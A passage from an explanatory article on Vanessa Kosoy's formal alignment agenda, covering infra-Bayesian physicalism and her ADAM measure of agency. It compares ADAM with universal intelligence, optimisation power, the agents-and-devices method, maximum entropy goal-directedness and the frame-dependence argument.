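People may also have no utility function to infer. Kosoy replies that calling an AI "aligned" or "safe" already assumes we have more or less well-defined values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. She adds that people often change their behaviour once they learn it is irrational, which suggests the behaviour comes from noise or limited resources rather than from what they want. If a person is better described as several agents, or as one whose preferences change over time, she would either extend the theory or hope that the parts cooperate well enough to act as one agent.

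This is a good reason to start with a simple model, but it does not show that ADAM would find the values people endorse. What people endorse can depend on which arguments they have heard, as it did for the participants who changed their minds about the Allais paradox.

Finally, Kosoy has not decided what kind of agent a person is. A cartesian agent describes the world in terms of its own actions and observations, as AIXI does. A physicalist agent describes it in terms of the computations that are running, and regards itself as one of them. She considers three options:

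- Model both the user and the AI as physicalist agents.
- Model the user as a cartesian agent, and build an AI that describes the world from the user's point of view instead of its own. This is only a sketch.
- Model the user as a cartesian agent but the AI as a physicalist one, and translate the user's utility function into physicalist terms.

When Kosoy set out these options in 2023, the two with a physicalist AI had a serious flaw. FCR still included the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that a computation not run. People do have such preferences. For example, they may want nobody to simulate a mind in agony. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the post that introduced the framework, Kosoy called this apparent conflict the strongest objection to the framework. Every solution she then knew of required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

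She later found a solution that seems satisfactory to her, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* sets out the mathematics. The original method for inferring from physics which computations are running always left open the possibility that all of them are. The new method drops possibilities that include more running computations than necessary, so one can conclude that a program is not running, and the monotonicity principle disappears. Oddly, someone who starts with no information about how physics and computation are related and applies the new method will confidently conclude that they are unrelated.

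The change removes the main objection to a physicalist AI but does not settle how to model the user. Treating both as physicalist agents would have two advantages, though neither is evidence that people are physicalist agents. First, physicalist agents all have preferences about which computations run and with what results, whereas Cartesian agents with different observations have utility functions over different things, so it is hard to define a shared goal for them. Second, Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence will reach similar beliefs, which would help the AI meet the part of Criterion A that concerns beliefs.

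With monotonicity resolved, the largest gap in FCR is the lack of a learning theory. Researchers still need to prove regret bounds for physicalist agents, which are limits on how much an agent loses by having to learn about its environment. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats these bounds as essential for proving that an agent is safe and as a natural way to define what makes an algorithm an agent. Regret bounds might therefore offer an alternative to ADAM for detecting agents.

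Kosoy has since said, for herself and her research organisation CORAL, that she hopes to build a superintelligent AI based on COSI or a successor. She would do so only once the theory is much more developed and researchers have tested its assumptions extensively, both mathematically and in scaled-down models. She would also wait until she could not feasibly delay any longer because other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She supports a global moratorium on AI that would include CORAL.

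## How ADAM differs from other formal measures

ADAM takes only a policy as input and treats both the goal and the prior as unknown. Other formal measures need more input, usually a goal, but some are much easier to calculate.

### Universal intelligence

The best known is universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ(π).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V_μ(π) is the expected total reward of π in μ. Simpler environments get more weight, as in a Solomonoff prior. The environment defines the goal through the reward it sends the agent at every step.

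Υ measures how well an agent performs across many environments, so IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which can only play chess, scores very low. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. A specialist can score highly on ADAM, which requires only one goal and one prior that explain the policy well.

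The choice of universal Turing machine is a serious problem for Υ. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that for any computable policy π there is a machine on which π scores as close to the maximum as one likes. Their proof formalizes the paranoid priors described earlier. Let ξ be an ordinary Solomonoff prior, and let ν be a world that behaves like ξ until the agent departs from π, after which the reward is always zero. The new prior mixes ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so experience never shifts the weight between them. If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1+ε). The agent should therefore follow π whenever the expected reward for doing so is more than ε.

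On such a machine, even "do nothing" is nearly the most intelligent policy. One can also choose a machine that makes AIXI score badly. If AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward, AIXI scores at most ε, while other policies score at least 1 − ε.

ADAM allows rigged machines as explanations, but the machine in the proof has to contain a program for π, so the penalty for describing the machine cancels any score the explanation could gain. Leike and Hutter considered a similar remedy for AIXI, allowing only machines with a short interpreter on a reference machine, but objected that this just moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. ADAM's choice of M₀ is also arbitrary, but changing M₀ shifts the score by at most a constant.

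Kosoy's definition with the KL divergence lacks this protection. For example, suppose a table lists 10,000 random button presses, and in one possible world a lamp stays on until the first departure from the table, then goes dark for ever. A prior that gives this world all but 2⁻²⁰ of its weight, and the rest to the default prior, incurs a penalty of at most 20 bits. If a lit lamp at press t has utility 1/(t(t+1)), departing from the table within the first 10,000 presses loses about 1/10,000 or more, while the default prior's share can add at most about 1/1,000,000. To do at least as well, a rival policy therefore has to reproduce the table, so the random presses score nearly 10,000 bits instead of about zero.

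*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out another weakness of Υ. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the simpler ones almost completely determines the score. A lookup table that memorises enough of AIXI's first actions can therefore get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. ADAM uses expected utility only to rank policies, so AIXI can score infinitely many bits while every such table has a finite score. The drawback is that a large difference in ADAM score can come from a difference in expected utility too small for any experiment to detect.

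### Optimisation power and two variants of ADAM

ADAM is closer to optimisation power, a measure of how unlikely a result would be by chance. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) starts with a preference ordering and a weighting over possible outcomes. Optimisation power, in bits, is −log₂ of the weighted share of outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the optimisation power is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits.

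Yudkowsky suggests rating plans in the same way, by how improbably high their expected utility is among all possible plans. If the plans are policies, and a program of n bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ, this is nearly ADAM with the goal and prior fixed. If the shortest program that does at least as well as π is 3,000 bits long, coin flips will produce that program with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰. Longer programs that do as well raise the total probability of matching π.

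Kosoy's variant g′ counts those longer programs too. Let P be the probability that a policy drawn from a Solomonoff prior over policies does at least as well as π. Then

g′(π) = sup over U and M of [ log₂(1/P) − K(U, M) ].

The other variant, g″, averages over explanations instead of searching for the best one. It is log₂ of the expected value of 1/P when U and M are drawn from a Solomonoff prior. An explanation of 300 bits for which P is 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰ scores 2,700 bits under g′. In g″ it has a weight of about 2⁻³⁰⁰ and adds about 2²⁷⁰⁰ to the average, so g″ is at least about 2,700 bits. Up to a constant, g′ is therefore never larger than g or g″. Whether all three are equal up to a constant is an open question.

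The values of g and g′ could differ if many long programs match π but no short one does. Suppose the shortest programs that match π are 3,000 bits long and there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ of them. P is then at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the 300-bit explanation scores at most 700 bits under g′ and 2,700 under g. A short program could not remove this difference by searching for one of the long ones, because no program can tell in general which policies succeed under a Solomonoff prior.

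Kosoy slightly prefers g because of the policies πₙ described earlier. Under g, almost their whole description counts towards their agency. For g′, she can show only that πₙ scores at least about n, and K(πₙ) might be much larger.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised an objection that also applies to ADAM. Suppose every optimiser achieves at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 attempts. Deciding whether an optimiser was at work requires comparing how probable the actual result is with and without one. An ADAM score measures how hard a policy's performance is to match, not how probable it is that the policy belongs to an agent.

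### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate such a probability in *Agents and Devices*. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system mechanically and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while an agent is described by what it optimises. The mechanical description is better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is about as easy to describe one way as the other. For a neural network that plays Go, "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

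Their method averages over many possible devices and many possible agents, and gives the two groups equal prior probability. If p_device and p_agent are the probabilities that the groups assign to the observed actions, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = p_agent / (p_agent + p_device).

They test this in a grid where a triangle moves among four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons, while a device chooses each move based on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows 4²⁴ different rules. Both can make mistakes at an unknown rate.

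Suppose the triangle moves ten squares straight towards a balloon over empty ground. Orseau and colleagues' formulas give a p_agent of about 1/44 and a p_device of 1/286, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 87%. If it instead paces a corridor for 40 moves and turns only at the walls, about half its moves are wrong for reaching any given balloon, while a simple rule fits them all. The probability that it is an agent is then far below one in a billion. They also let agents change goals, and find that agents that do so rarely are still classified as agents.

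This method needs only a record of behaviour, whereas ADAM needs the whole policy. However, this method also requires the user to supply the environment and the candidate goals and devices. If every program counts as a device, one of the devices is an interpreter that can run any agent, and its length limits the odds in favour of an agent. The limit is 2⁴⁰⁰ to 1 for a 400-bit interpreter, but only 32 to 1 in a language where the interpreter takes 5 bits. The limit therefore depends on the language, whereas ADAM scores can exceed any such constant.

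Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for running time and compensating with a double penalty on the length of the goal. Without the second penalty, everything might look like an agent, because agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning. Kosoy's measure C has less need of this correction, because it also penalises the time it takes to evaluate the utility function.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

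Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the easiest of these measures to apply. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define it by how well a goal predicts a system's decisions. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. These policies serve as models of an agent with that goal at every level of skill. The score is

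MEG_U(π) = max over these models of E_π[ Σ ( log p(D) − log(1/n) ) ],

where the sum runs over decisions, p(D) is the probability that the model gives to the decision actually taken, and n is the number of options.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" illustrates MEG with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model assigns this probability 0.8, and the average natural logarithm of its predictions is −0.50. Predicting left and right with equal probability gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because MEG counts doing reliably badly as equally strong evidence of goal-directedness. With the prior fixed, ADAM would distinguish between these two goals.

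If the goal is unknown, one takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. Contrived goals are again a problem, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal defined over its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over other variables, such as the mouse's position, and mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative. ADAM uses such a penalty, so its utility functions can depend on actions.

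*Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without entering the cliff squares between them, while wind pushes it an extra square upwards with a probability of 0.3. The goal square gives a reward of 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. When the goal is unknown, the experiment uses a small neural network trained to find the utility function that best predicts the policy.

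In one experiment, a growing share of the agent's actions was made random. With 10% random actions, the score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the network found. At 50%, these fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1.

In the other experiment the agent acted optimally while they enlarged the goal from one square to four:

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score with the goal unknown |
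|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They conclude that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal, although the score rises slightly at the last step. When the goal is unknown, the score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicts this behaviour better. In the first row, the search over utility functions scored 34.3, against 37.8 for the true reward, though it should do at least as well if the network can represent that reward. The algorithm guarantees only a lower bound for an unknown goal.

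MEG requires someone to choose the decisions and the variables the goal may concern, and to run different policies in the environment. A poor choice of variables can cause MEG to miss a goal. The score also depends on the situations the system usually encounters, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if an early decision leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG inside neural networks by defining goals over a network's hidden states.

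ADAM has no comparable algorithm, and no program could calculate it exactly. Suppose a 5,000-bit program could calculate g for every policy that follows a finite table and then always presses A. A few hundred more bits would let it go through the tables in order and stop at the first that scores above a million. Such a table exists because, for any given length, some table outperforms every policy with a program that short. But the extended program would specify that table's policy in under 6,000 bits, so the policy couldn't score much above 6,000. The same argument rules out any program that approximates g within a fixed margin of error.

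| Measure | What one must supply | What the number means | Arbitrary choices | Computable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Policy, reward signal, machine | Average reward over all environments | The machine can overturn the ranking | No |
| Optimisation power | Goal, weighting of outcomes | Improbability of doing as well by chance | The weighting | In small cases |
| Agent or device | Behaviour, environment, candidate goals and devices | Probability of being an agent | The candidates and their priors | In small cases |
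| MEG | Decisions, goal variables, access to the environment | How much better than chance a goal predicts decisions | The variables | In small cases; a lower bound if the goal is unknown |
| ADAM | Policy, reference machine | Length of the shortest equally good program minus that of the explanation | The machine, up to a constant | No |

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

All five measures presuppose a boundary between the system and its environment. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measure of agency depends on choices such as where to draw this boundary. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking for any of these properties requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine, and they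 call the four choices together a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

For goals, Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C, which one could describe as wanting that temperature. Dismissing this description requires a principle such as Occam's razor, which they count as part of the frame. ADAM contains such a principle and gives the broken thermostat a score near zero, because a very short program produces the same output. A different reference machine could give it a high score only if the constant relating the two machines were equally large. Someone could still reject the principle, but having to choose a principle does not show that every choice is equally good. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame and suggest predictive power as one possible criterion.

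Whether a system is adaptive also depends on the definition. A fixed rule from inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change. ADAM doesn't need a definition of adaptation, because responding to observations affects the score only through expected utility.

The source of an action is harder to separate from the choice of variables. Abel and colleagues cite an algorithm by Kenton and colleagues for finding agents in a causal model. MacDermott and colleagues show that the algorithm finds an agent in their mouse example only if certain variables are labeled "mechanism", even though the causal structure is the same without the labels. ADAM doesn't test where an action originates. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it also has a policy, but the policy is very short, so the wall scores about zero. Whoever applies the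 formula still has to decide which events count as actions.

That decision is part of drawing the boundary, and here Abel and colleagues' argument applies fully to ADAM. Suppose someone plays chess by copying the moves of a computer beside the board. If the computer is part of the player, the policy is a strong chess program and could score thousands of bits under a version of ADAM that penalizes running time. If the computer is part of the environment, its suggestions are observations, and the policy is "play the suggested move", which takes only a few bits to specify. The reference machine is the same in both cases, so the invariance of g doesn't remove the difference. Kosoy plans to use FCR to find the running programs and then score those, but they would presumably include both the person alone and the person with the computer.
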